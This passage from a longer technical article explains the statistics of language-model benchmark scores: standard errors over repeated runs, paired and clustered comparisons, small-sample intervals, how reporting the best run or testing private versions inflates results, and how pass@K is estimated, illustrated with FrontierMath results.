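This ceiling is 3 when $p$ is spread evenly. Zhou and colleagues found much lower values on their coding problems, with a median of 1.34 and a range of 1.05 to 1.71 across the 14 models with consistent settings. The values were low because the models usually either solved a problem every time or failed it every time. Unlimited repeats would narrow the new-task interval by 14% for the median model and 23% for the model that benefited most.

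*L2-Bench* (2026), a 1,000-task benchmark for language teaching, supports the same conclusion. With three runs per task, differences between tasks made up 85% to 92% of the variance, which implies that adding runs can reduce the variance of a single-run benchmark score by a factor of at most roughly 1.3 to 1.5.

Averaging can reduce error more on other benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues ran four open models 50 times each on four benchmarks. Averaging the 50 runs reduced the variance expected for one sampled run by a factor of about 1.2 for Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, and about 4.0 for Ministral 8B on MuSR, where its standard error fell from 1.8 to 0.9 points.

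Temperature probably explains part of the difference. Zhou and colleagues used 0.3, and they warn that their figures may not hold at higher settings. The benchmark matters too, because a model can be consistent on one set of tasks and erratic on another.

A small pilot can show whether more runs are worthwhile. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs on half the problems predicted the ceiling on the other half with an average error of about 0.2 to 0.3. They see this as the main reason to repeat a benchmark like theirs. The extra runs barely narrow the new-task interval, but an evaluator needs them to calculate the fixed-task interval.

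### Comparing two models on the same tasks

When two models attempt the same tasks, they tend to find the same ones hard. An unusually hard set of tasks lowers both scores, and much of that effect cancels in the difference between them. A paired comparison uses this. The evaluator subtracts one model's average from the other's on each task, then calculates the new-task standard error of those N differences. For models A and B with M attempts each, the variance is

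$$\text{Var}(A-B)=\frac{1}{N}\left(\text{Var}(p_A-p_B)+\frac{E[p_A(1-p_A)]+E[p_B(1-p_B)]}{M}\right)$$

where

$$\text{Var}(p_A-p_B)=\text{Var}(p_A)+\text{Var}(p_B)-2\,\text{Cov}(p_A,p_B)$$

Suppose that each model's chance $p$ of answering a task correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two models. Each variance is 1/12 and the covariance is 1/24, so $\text{Var}(p_A-p_B)$ is 1/12. An unpaired comparison would use 1/6, so pairing halves the variance when attempts are unlimited. With one attempt per task, pairing lowers the variance only from 1/2 to 5/12, because it doesn't cancel the noise in the answers.

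Repeats can therefore do more for a comparison than for a single score. On a benchmark of 198 questions, one attempt per question would have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 12.9 points, with the same 5% false-alarm rate as before. Ten attempts per question would lower the detectable gap to 6.8 points. Miller gives 13.2 and 7.5 points because of an arithmetic slip that puts $\text{Var}(p_A-p_B)$ at 1/9 instead of 1/12. The same slip leads Miller to estimate that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions when the answers have no sampling noise, but the correct figure is about 727.

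Wang tested the idea on more than 100,000 pairs of models. In paired comparisons at temperatures of 0.7 to 1, the noise from the models' answers was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. The table gives Wang's HumanEval figures for models that solve about half of the benchmark's 164 programming problems.

| Method | Gap needed for significance at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one attempt | 11 points |
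| Unpaired, averaged | 8 points |
| Paired, one attempt | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged | 2–4 points |

The gain from averaging can be even larger when comparing two versions of one model. Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. The noise from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the noise from the answers. Averaging each training run's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the gap between them from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5.

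Pairing helps to reconcile Wang's enthusiasm for averaging with the low ceiling that Zhou and colleagues report. Their ceiling applies to one model's score, which varies mainly because some tasks are harder than others. Pairing removes much of that variation, and what remains is mostly noise that repeats can reduce. But pairing doesn't guarantee a clear ranking. Using paired comparisons with five runs per model, Zhou and colleagues couldn't separate 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on their leaderboard at the 95% level.

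Readers often have only one published single-run score for each of two models. Wang found that the paired standard error of the difference is usually close to the standard error of one score in this case, $\sqrt{s(1-s)/N}$, where $s$ is the score and $N$ is the number of questions. For two models near 60% on SWE-bench Verified, this standard error is 2.2 points, so a gap of less than about 4.3 points isn't significant at the 5% level.

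Pairing does not change the fixed-task error. With the tasks held constant, pairing has no variation in difficulty to cancel, and the two models' run noise adds up.

### Questions that come in groups

The formulas so far assume that the tasks are independent draws, but many benchmarks include several questions about one passage, translations of one question into several languages, or many tasks from one software project. A model that misreads a passage may get every question about it wrong, so ten questions about one passage carry less information than ten questions that are each about a different passage.

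Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error. It adds up the deviations from the average within each group before squaring them, so errors in the same direction reinforce each other:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(\hat p_i-\bar x)\Big)^2}$$

Here $c$ indexes the groups. In results from Anthropic models, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one for DROP (9,622 questions about 588 passages), 1.88 times for MGSM (250 mathematics problems in ten languages), and only 1.10 times for RACE-H, another reading test.

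Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the effect on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the set had ten variants from each of ten templates. Ordinary 95% intervals were about equally wide in both cases, but 99% of them contained the true score in the first case and only 51% in the second.

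Grouping matters much less on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 projects. For a typical submission, differences between projects explained only about 3% of the variation in outcomes. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much precision as 26 tasks drawn at random.

Clustered methods need enough groups to measure how much the groups differ. When Qiu resampled whole projects from a set with only two, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time. With one project, they never contained it. Qiu instead estimated the similarity within projects from other systems' published results and widened the ordinary intervals accordingly. The widened intervals contained the true score 94–95% of the time. Publishing results for each task therefore also helps people who evaluate later models.

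### When attempts are not independent

These standard errors assume that attempts are independent, but some of the results from Zhang and colleagues are hard to reconcile with that assumption. MMLU-Pro has 12,187 questions, so the best and worst of 50 independent runs should differ by at most about 2 points. The gap was 1.3 points for Qwen 2.5 7B but 10.0 for Llama 3.1 8B. On the 1,319 problems of GSM8K, Llama's gap was 18.6 points, while independent attempts would give at most about 4.4. Something seems to have affected many answers in the same run, and the published standard errors of 0.39 and 0.68 points don't account for it.

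A paper at an ICML 2026 workshop takes up a related problem. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, used a Rasch model, which predicts each success probability from the model's overall ability and the task's difficulty. If attempts are independent, the number of successes in M attempts follows the binomial distribution, with variance $Mp(1-p)$. Their extended version, a beta-binomial, lets the success probability itself vary around the predicted value. In the usual notation, the variance becomes

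$$Mp(1-p)\left(1+\frac{M-1}{\kappa+1}\right)$$

where a smaller $\kappa$ means more extra variation. With five attempts and $\kappa$ = 9, for example, the variance is 1.4 times the binomial value.

The beta-binomial fitted the results much better on both AIME 2025 and Toolathlon, an agent benchmark. Buran and Čadek conclude that standard approaches substantially underestimate uncertainty, although the model rankings hardly changed. *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether systems can rediscover known software vulnerabilities, also reports that repeated passes were more alike than the binomial model allows.

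Only some of these findings count against Miller's formula. The Rasch model assumes that the same tasks are hard for every system. If one system is unusually good at geometry, its results will vary more than the Rasch model predicts, even if its attempts are independent. Miller's formula lets each task have its own $p$ for each model, so it covers that case. But if one fault affects many attempts, the fixed-task error will be too small. Spreading the runs over several days and machines would help expose such faults.

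### Error bars on small benchmarks

The usual 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that many benchmarks are too small for this. If a model solves all 20 tasks in a benchmark, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. If it solves 27 of 30, the interval runs from 79% to 101%.

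They simulated thousands of small benchmarks with known success rates and checked how often each type of interval contained the true value. With 100 tasks, nominal 95% intervals from the bell-curve rule did so 92.5% of the time, and smaller benchmarks did worse. For a single model with one attempt per task, they recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The Wilson interval is

$$\frac{s+\dfrac{z^2}{2N}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{s(1-s)}{N}+\dfrac{z^2}{4N^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{N}}$$

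with $z$ = 1.96 for 95% confidence. It gives 84% to 100% for a model that solves 20 of 20 tasks and 74% to 97% for one that solves 27 of 30. For paired comparisons and grouped questions on small benchmarks, only their Bayesian models had the right coverage.

Defenders of the simple rule reply that it works well enough on benchmarks of moderate size. Miller recommends it for evaluations with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept it for benchmarks with thousands. The job site Indeed, in *bootstrap confidence intervals for llm evaluation* (2026), simulated 200 inputs with five runs each and found that the simple interval contained the true accuracy 94.7% of the time. This was a fairly easy test because the accuracy was 70% and the inputs differed very little in difficulty.

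The bootstrap isn't a safe alternative for small samples. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) also warns against it for evaluations with fewer than 100 items. But Arawjo found that a Bayesian method for paired pass-or-fail results becomes less reliable above about 125 items, so no single method suits every sample size.

The objection seems decisive for one model with one attempt per task, since the Wilson interval is just as easy to calculate. The choice is harder with several attempts per task, because putting all M × N attempts into the Wilson formula would repeat the pooling mistake. The pooled intervals that Zhou and colleagues tested were Wilson intervals. A hierarchical Bayesian model can handle both the repeated attempts and the small number of tasks, but it requires more assumptions. None of these methods can make a 30-task benchmark a precise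 measure of mathematical ability in general.

### What an average leaves out

The main objection to reporting averages is that very different models can have the same average. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. A *consistent* model always solves 50 of them and never solves the rest, while an *erratic* model has a 50% chance on every task. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. If each model attempts every task five times, the consistent model solves the same 50 tasks every time. The erratic model solves about 97 tasks at least once, but only about three in all five attempts.

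The two models are equally good for someone who will send each request once and accept the answer, and the average is the right summary for that user. The difference between them matters to a user who can check answers and retry, or who needs the same task to work every time. It also matters to developers. Arawjo notes that averaging over runs hides the disagreement on individual items that made the results unstable.

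Publishing both standard errors recovers much of the lost information. With ten runs, the consistent model has a fixed-task standard error of 0 and a new-task standard error of about 5 points. For the erratic model, both are about 1.6 points. A single run can't distinguish the two models, because it gives both a new-task standard error of 5 points and can't be used to estimate the fixed-task standard error.

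The success rates on individual tasks give more information than their average. Zhang and colleagues found that these rates clustered near 0 and 1 on GSM8K but were spread widely on MMLU-Pro, IFEval and MuSR. The rates can also help identify faulty questions. The researchers picked out 18 GSM8K problems that Llama 3.1 70B solved in at most 10% of attempts while giving much the same answer each time. Eight turned out to be mislabelled or ambiguous.

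With only a few attempts per task, the observed rates exaggerate how much $p$ varies across tasks, because a task with $p$ = 0.5 can easily have an observed rate of 0 or 100%. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) correct for this in *Few Trials, Many Metrics* by fitting a smooth distribution of $p$ to the success counts. They use the fitted distribution to estimate the average and to predict how many tasks the model would solve at least once, or every time, in a longer series of attempts. When they used five attempts at each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025 to predict results for 60 attempts, the 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide.

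## Reporting the best of several runs

An evaluator who runs a benchmark several times can publish the best run's score instead of the average. People call this "best of K", but the phrase can also mean taking the best attempt at each task across all runs, which gives pass@K on pass-or-fail tasks.

### The same five runs give 60.7% or 66.6%

For the four example tasks, with success probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, the expected score of the best of five runs is 60.7%. The calculation starts with the probability that one run solves a given number of tasks. For example, a run solves three with probability 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 10.8%. Adding these probabilities gives the probability that a run solves at most a given number of tasks, and raising that sum to the fifth power gives the probability that none of the five runs solves more.

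| Tasks solved | Chance in one run | This many or fewer, one run | This many or fewer, all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2% | 3.2% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 34.4% | 37.6% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 51.6% | 89.2% | 56.5% |
| 3 | 10.8% | 100% | 100% |

The steps between rows of the last column are the probabilities for the best run. It solves one task 0.8% of the time, two tasks 55.7% of the time and three tasks 43.5% of the time, so its expected score is

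$$\frac{1(0.008)+2(0.557)+3(0.435)}{4}=60.7\%$$

The best attempt per task needs only the chance of at least one success on each task:

$$\frac{(1-0.1^5)+(1-0.4^5)+(1-0.8^5)+0}{4}=66.6\%$$

The two numbers are close only because the benchmark is tiny. The erratic model described earlier, with a 50% chance on each of 100 tasks, solves about 97% of them at least once in five runs, but its best run of the five is expected to score only about 56%. Even the best run fails many tasks that other runs solve, and taking the best attempt per task counts those tasks as solved.

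### How far the best run overstates the average

Suppose run scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Let Φ(z) be the chance that one run lands no more than z standard deviations above the mean. The best of K independent runs stays below that level only if all K of them do, which has probability $\Phi(z)^K$. Differentiating gives the density of the best run, and averaging z over that density gives the number of standard deviations by which it beats the mean:

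$$c_K=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,K\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{K-1}\,dz\qquad\qquad E[\text{best run of }K]=\mu+c_K\,\sigma$$

Here φ is the standard normal density, or bell curve. The table gives $c_K$ and the resulting overstatement for standard deviations of 1.5 and 5 points. The first is the median in the SWE-bench Verified study by Bjarnason and colleagues, and the second is typical of a 30-problem mathematics competition.

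| Runs (K) | $c_K$ | Overstatement at σ = 1.5 | Overstatement at σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 points | 2.8 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 points | 5.8 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 points | 7.7 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.8 points | 9.3 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.8 points | 12.5 points |

Reporting the best of ten runs therefore adds about 2.3 points to a SWE-bench Verified score with no change in the model. For Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym at temperature 0.6, the best of ten measured runs scored 2.5 points above the average, close to the formula's estimate of about 2.2.

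Going from one run to ten raises the expected best score by 1.54 standard deviations, and the next 90 runs add less than one more. The number of tasks matters more than the number of runs. If attempts are independent, σ can't exceed $0.5/\sqrt{N}$, so the best of ten overstates the average by at most about 14 points on 30 tasks, 3.4 points on 500 and 1.1 points on 5,000.

Reporting the best run distorts comparisons more than these figures suggest. Suppose a developer publishes the best of ten runs of a new agent next to a single run of an older, equally good one. All 11 runs come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to score highest. Ignoring ties, the new agent comes out ahead 10 times in 11.

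Reporting the best run also favors inconsistent models. The consistent model, which always solves the same 50 of 100 tasks, scores exactly 50% in its best run, however many times the evaluator repeats the benchmark. The erratic model scores about 58% in its best run out of 10. Its users don't get those extra 8 points, because its next run will still score 50% on average.

If the evaluator states K and σ, a reader can subtract $c_K\sigma$ from the reported score to estimate the average. Without K, the reader can't tell an inflated score from the score of a single run.

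### What choosing the best seed adds

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) measured the effect of running a benchmark with many random seeds and publishing the top score, for conventional classifiers on spreadsheet-like data. The experiment used 1,965 of the 2,047 datasets in the corpus. It scored classifiers by AUC, which runs from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 for a classifier that guesses.

For random forests, which use randomness in training, the best of 10 seeds beat the average seed by 0.016 AUC, and the best of 100 beat it by 0.026. Logistic regression gives the same model for every seed, so its gain was zero. Roth fits a logarithmic curve to the random-forest results, but the bell-curve formula describes them just as well. It predicts a gain from 100 seeds that is 2.51/1.54 = 1.63 times the gain from 10, and the measured ratio is also 1.63.

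The absolute size of the gain is less certain. Another experiment in the same paper put the gain from the best of 10 seeds at 0.045 AUC, almost three times as much. The gain also depended heavily on the amount of data, averaging 0.137 with 50 rows, 0.059 with 2,000 and 0.007 with 5,000, although part of the last drop may come from a change in the group of datasets.

Roth simulated seed selection but did not measure how often researchers do it, and the results don't transfer directly to language models. Still, choosing the best seed can raise a language model's score substantially on small benchmarks. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models with 20 seeds each and found that a model's score could vary by up to 15 points on AIME'24 and up to 13 on AMC'23, a set of 40 problems. If the average lies near the middle of a 15-point range, the best seed scores 7 or 8 points above the average.

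### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Developers can also select among versions of a model. The best-documented case is from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The leaderboard uses a statistical method to turn the votes into a rating for each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

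"The Leaderboard Illusion" showed that noise alone can raise a developer's best rating by submitting the same 8-billion-parameter Cohere model to Chatbot Arena twice under different names. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlap, so the gap between them is ordinary noise. It also denied favoring larger companies, saying any developer could submit as many versions as capacity allowed. By its own analysis, testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes raises the winner's rating by about 11 points, and the gain fades as new votes arrive after release.

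The overlap doesn't resolve the objection, because choosing the higher of two noisy ratings inflates the result. LMArena has a stronger case about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but they report about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena replied that a simulation of this kind mostly reflects the spread its designers chose.

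The formula above gives a better idea of how much picking the best version inflates a rating. The identical copies had margins of about ±20 points. If these are 95% intervals, each rating had a standard error of about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would be overrated by about 20 points on average. LMArena's figure of 11 points for 50 versions implies a standard error of about 5. The two sides' standard errors therefore differ by only about a factor of two, and four times as many votes would halve the larger one.

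Real versions of a model aren't identical, but they succeed and fail on many of the same questions, so their scores tend to rise and fall together and there are fewer chances of a lucky outlier. Yang and Chen (2026) calculated in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that the best of 27 related versions needs the same margin to be convincing as the best of 5 to 19 independent versions, depending on how strongly the scores are correlated.

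Some versions are also better than others, and finding the best one is a legitimate part of development, as LMArena argues. Roth's results separate this real gain from luck. On datasets of 100,000 rows, choosing the best seed added only 0.003 AUC, but choosing the best of ten model configurations still added 0.035, because some configurations worked better. A developer can keep the real gain and remove most of the luck by using one set of runs to choose a version and a new set to score it. New runs on the same tasks remove the luck in the answers, but the chosen version may still suit those tasks unusually well.

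If a model was chosen from more than ten versions tested in parallel, LMArena planned to label its rating "provisional" until it had received 2,000 new votes after release. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every version's score permanently and to limit how many versions a company could test at once.

### The top of a leaderboard is also a maximum

The top score on a leaderboard is the highest of many noisy scores, so it tends to be too high even if every developer runs the benchmark once and submits that score. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates this bias by repeatedly drawing smaller sets of tasks from a leaderboard's results and ranking the models again on each set. It measures how far each winner's score on the smaller set exceeds its score on the full benchmark, then scales the excess to the full number of tasks.

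The SWE-bench Verified leaderboard had 173 entries, with two tied for first at 79.2%. The estimated overstatement in that score was 0.9 points, which, like the new-task standard error, includes luck in the choice of tasks. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those rises were smaller than the estimated overstatement. To check the method, Xu and colleagues chose winners on half of a benchmark's tasks and scored them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.4 to 0.7 points.

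### When the agent can see its own score

Reporting the best result is easiest to justify for optimisation tasks, such as making a program faster or training a more accurate model. If the agent can measure its own result while it works, anyone can make K attempts and keep the best one. That attempt produces a file that can be reused without losing quality, whereas a lucky run on a question-and-answer benchmark produces nothing comparable.

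Some benchmarks define their score as the best of several attempts. *Frontier-Eng* (2026) has 47 engineering tasks and scores an agent on the best valid solution it finds within a fixed budget, with failed attempts counting toward that budget. When a task's evaluation is itself random, it averages repeated measurements, which limits the reward for a lucky measurement.

RE-Bench, an earlier example from 2024, consists of machine-learning research problems with a numerical score and no pass mark. In METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), the evaluators applied best-of-K to six of them. To estimate what DeepSeek-V3 could do in one hour, they ran it twice for 30 minutes on each task and kept the better result. For the two-hour estimate they kept the best of four 30-minute runs, for four hours the best of eight, and so on. With eight hours per task, the model did about as well as a human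 expert at the 24th percentile.

The evaluators did something similar for people, simulating 16 hours of human work by taking the better result from two experts' eight-hour attempts. They had 71 such attempts from 61 experts. The comparison with models isn't quite even, because two experts differ in skill and not only by chance, as two runs of one model do.

METR left out a seventh task, a small experiment on scaling laws. Models often did well on it by happening to pick good numbers, and the evaluators felt that best-of-K gave the models an unfair advantage on this task.

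*Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* (joelbkr), a later post by researchers at METR, defends the general approach. It reports that a single RE-Bench attempt usually stops improving after a while, but the best score kept rising with more attempts, well past the point where the researchers had expected it to level off. Because agents can typically see their scores on these tasks, a scaffold could run the attempts in sequence and submit the best one. On this view, a single attempt's score understates what a user could get from the model.

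The argument depends on the visible score matching the final score. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 26 long engineering tasks. Agents can test their work on the cases provided, but the final score comes from hidden cases. Fourteen models attempted every task eight times. Taking the best of the eight hidden scores on each task raised the results of the seven strongest models by 14 to 18 points. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, rose from 54.6% to 68.3%. A user couldn't pick out those best runs without the hidden cases.

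On the 21 tasks where both scores were available, choosing the attempt with the best visible score raised the hidden score by 6.4 points over a random attempt, about half of the possible gain. This method achieved 71% of the possible gain in physical engineering but only 34% in software, where one attempt in seven passed every visible check and scored zero on the hidden cases. On a task about detecting faults in machine bearings, every attempt had a perfect visible score, so visible scores were no help in choosing between them.

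Even a valid best-of-K result takes K times the computation of a single run, which a user might put to better use. *STARK* (2025), a paper on writing faster routines for graphics processors, calls best-of-K "unguided and wasteful" because each new attempt ignores what the earlier ones found. Cole and colleagues compared one full-length run with two half-length runs on five tasks, submitting whichever short run had the better visible score. The long run scored 5.7 points higher on average, and it would still have scored 3.4 points higher if the hidden grader had chosen between the short runs. On RE-Bench, by contrast, some agents did best with many 30-minute attempts and others with fewer two-hour attempts.

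## Counting a task as solved if any of K attempts succeeds

On a pass-or-fail benchmark, keeping the best attempt at each task means counting the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. All K attempts at a task fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, so averaging over the tasks gives

$$\text{pass@}K=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^K\right]$$

The metric comes from research on code generation. Researchers had mostly graded a generated program by how closely its text matched a reference solution, which penalises correct programs that solve the problem differently. In a 2019 paper on translating pseudocode into code, Kulal and colleagues instead generated K programs per problem, ran them, and counted the problem as solved if any of them passed a set of unit tests.

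*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced OpenAI's Codex model, the HumanEval benchmark and the form of pass@K that evaluators still use. Codex solved 28.8% of the benchmark's 164 problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100. A version trained further on standalone functions solved 37.7% with one attempt and 77.5% with 100. Chen and colleagues argued that generating many programs and keeping one that works approximates how programmers try several approaches and fix bugs along the way.

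### Estimating pass@K from M attempts

The simplest method is to make exactly K attempts at each task and count the tasks with at least one success. This is noisy, because each task contributes either 0 or 1. Chen and colleagues instead collected 200 attempts per problem and used all of them to estimate pass@K for values of K up to 100.

Suppose that $c$ of the M attempts at a task succeed. There are $\binom{M}{K}$ ways to choose K of the M attempts, and $\binom{M-c}{K}$ of those choices contain only failures. The share of choices with at least one success is therefore

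$$\widehat{\text{pass@}K}=1-\frac{\binom{M-c}{K}}{\binom{M}{K}}$$

The benchmark's score is the average of this value over the tasks. If a task has fewer than K failures, the second term is zero and the task's estimate is 100%. M must be at least K, so ten attempts aren't enough to estimate pass@20.

The estimate is right on average. All K attempts in any given set fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, so the expected number of all-failure sets is $\binom{M}{K}(1-p)^K$. Dividing by $\binom{M}{K}$ gives $(1-p)^K$, the true chance of K failures. Tironi and colleagues give this proof.

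A tempting shortcut is to estimate $p$ as $c/M$ and put it into the original formula, which gives $1-(1-c/M)^K$. With M = 10, c = 3 and K = 5, the two methods give

$$1-\frac{\binom{7}{5}}{\binom{10}{5}}=1-\frac{21}{252}=0.917\qquad\qquad 1-0.7^5=0.832$$

If $p$ is 0.3, the true pass@5 is 0.832. The shortcut gives this value when three of the ten attempts succeed, but that doesn't make it the better method, because the number of successes varies. The table shows what each method gives for every possible count, and how often that count occurs for this $p$.

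| Successes in 10 attempts | How often | Unbiased estimate of pass@5 | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 12.1% | 50.0% | 41.0% |
| 2 | 23.3% | 77.8% | 67.2% |
| 3 | 26.7% | 91.7% | 83.2% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 97.6% | 92.2% |
| 5 | 10.3% | 99.6% | 96.9% |
| 6 or more | 4.7% | 100% | about 99% |
| **Average** | | **83.2%** | **76.0%** |

The shortcut is too low on average because its values level off as the successes increase, an effect called Jensen's inequality. Getting two successes instead of three lowers it by 16 points, while getting four instead of three raises it by only 9. Another explanation is that the shortcut corresponds to drawing five of the ten results with replacement, so the same failure can come up twice, leaving fewer distinct chances of a success.

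Binomial coefficients become enormous when M is 200, so Chen and colleagues published code that multiplies out a simpler product instead:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}K}=1-\prod_{j=M-c+1}^{M}\left(1-\frac{K}{j}\right)$$

For the example above, the product is 3/8 × 4/9 × 5/10 = 0.083, which again gives 0.917.

Collecting more than K attempts also makes the estimate less variable. For 100 tasks, each with a true pass@5 of 50%, five attempts per task give an estimate with a standard deviation of 5.0 points, and ten attempts reduce it to 3.3. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends collecting two to four times as many attempts as K. Tironi and colleagues also average the estimates for every K up to a chosen limit, so the score depends less on the choice of any single K.

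The best temperature also depends on K. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, and pass@K doesn't penalise the extra wrong ones. If a developer tunes the temperature separately for each K, the pass@1 and pass@100 scores in a table come from different settings of the model.

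### Epoch AI's repeated runs of FrontierMath

Supporters of pass@K argue that a single run shows only part of what a model can do. A small example comes from Tier 4, the hardest section of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, which had 48 research-level mathematics problems at the time. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but eight different problems across both, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

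The most thorough test of the argument is Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (October 2025). It covers the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, which range from hard undergraduate exercises to early doctoral research. The best score in any single run was 29%, and Epoch AI recommends that figure to people who want to use a model on similar problems. To find out what was "within reach", Epoch AI also counted every problem that any model had solved in any run.

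Earlier work had suggested that pass@K rises in proportion to the logarithm of K, so each doubling of K adds the same number of points. If that trend continued, every benchmark would eventually reach 100%. Epoch AI tested this with 32 runs of GPT-5, each with ten times the usual token budget. It had intended to use the model's high reasoning setting, but a bug left it on medium. It also had 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI carried out and Epoch AI graded.

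| K | GPT-5, pass@K | Gain from doubling | ChatGPT Agent, pass@K | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | – | 27% | – |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 points | 34% | 6.9 points |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 points | 40% | 5.9 points |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 points | 45% | 4.8 points |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 points | 49% | 4.0 points |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 points | – | – |

For both models, each doubling of K added about one point less than the doubling before it. Epoch AI extended this pattern and estimated that GPT-5 would level off below 50%. As a check, it gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and all 1,000 attempts failed.

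Adding other models' runs brought the total to 127 runs, which together solved 165 problems, or 57%, at least once. The models mostly succeeded on the same problems. GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one problem that no other group of runs had solved. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 such problems, probably because it was the only model in the study that could search the web. The 57% therefore combines the results of models with different tools and budgets, and is not the pass@K of any single model.

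The 70% ceiling involves more guesswork. Epoch AI estimated that further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent would add about 7 points to the 57%, assuming the two models would solve different new problems. It then added another 6 points for all the other models, assuming they had as much room to improve as ChatGPT Agent.

The check on ten problems only modestly supports this ceiling. Even if a quarter of the 125 unsolved problems were solvable within another 100 attempts, a random sample of ten would miss all of them about 5% of the time. Epoch AI also notes that no number of failures can distinguish a success probability of zero from a very small one. It would still call a problem within reach if solving it took ten steps and the model got each right half the time, although the model would need about 709 attempts for an even chance of solving it.

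Faulty problems are a more serious difficulty, because a model can fail a problem on every attempt if the answer key is wrong. Epoch AI allowed for errors in 10% of the problems and concluded that about 20% were beyond the models' ability. But a new version of the benchmark, released in June 2026, addressed errors in 42% of problems across all four tiers, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Some of these errors may not have made a problem unsolvable, but faulty problems may have caused some of the failures attributed to the models' limits.

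### Why each doubling of K adds less

The chance that a given task remains unsolved falls quickly as K grows. The benchmark score rises much more slowly, because the easier tasks are soon solved and a few very hard ones remain. For example, on three HumanEval problems in the Codex paper, Codex had a 0.9 chance per attempt of adding 1 to every number in a list, a 0.17 chance of summing the odd numbers in certain positions of a list, and a 0.005 chance of reversing a simple letter-shuffling code.

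| K | p = 0.9 | p = 0.17 | p = 0.005 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 17% | 0.5% | 36% |
| 10 | 100% | 84% | 5% | 63% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 39% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

After ten attempts, the hardest problem accounts for 86% of the expected failures. After 100, it accounts for nearly all of them, so the score can improve only as fast as the chance of solving that problem does.

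Doubling K raises a task's chance of being solved at least once by

$$(1-p)^K-(1-p)^{2K}$$

This gain is largest when the chance of K straight failures is one half, which happens when $p$ is roughly 0.7/K. So going from one attempt to two helps most on tasks with $p$ near 0.5, and going from 16 to 32 helps most on tasks with $p$ near 0.04. If a benchmark had equally many tasks at each of these levels of $p$, every doubling would add about the same number of points, matching the logarithmic rule. GPT-5's shrinking gains indicate that FrontierMath had fewer problems at each lower level. Many of the rest had success probabilities at or very close to zero.

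### Predicting what later models will solve

Epoch AI also defends pass@K as a forecast, arguing that if a model occasionally finds the ideas needed to solve a problem, a later model is more likely to solve it reliably. This can be tested on FrontierMath Tier 4, where models before GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 13 of the 48 problems at least once, and the best single score was 19%. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those 13 problems and 4 of the other 35.

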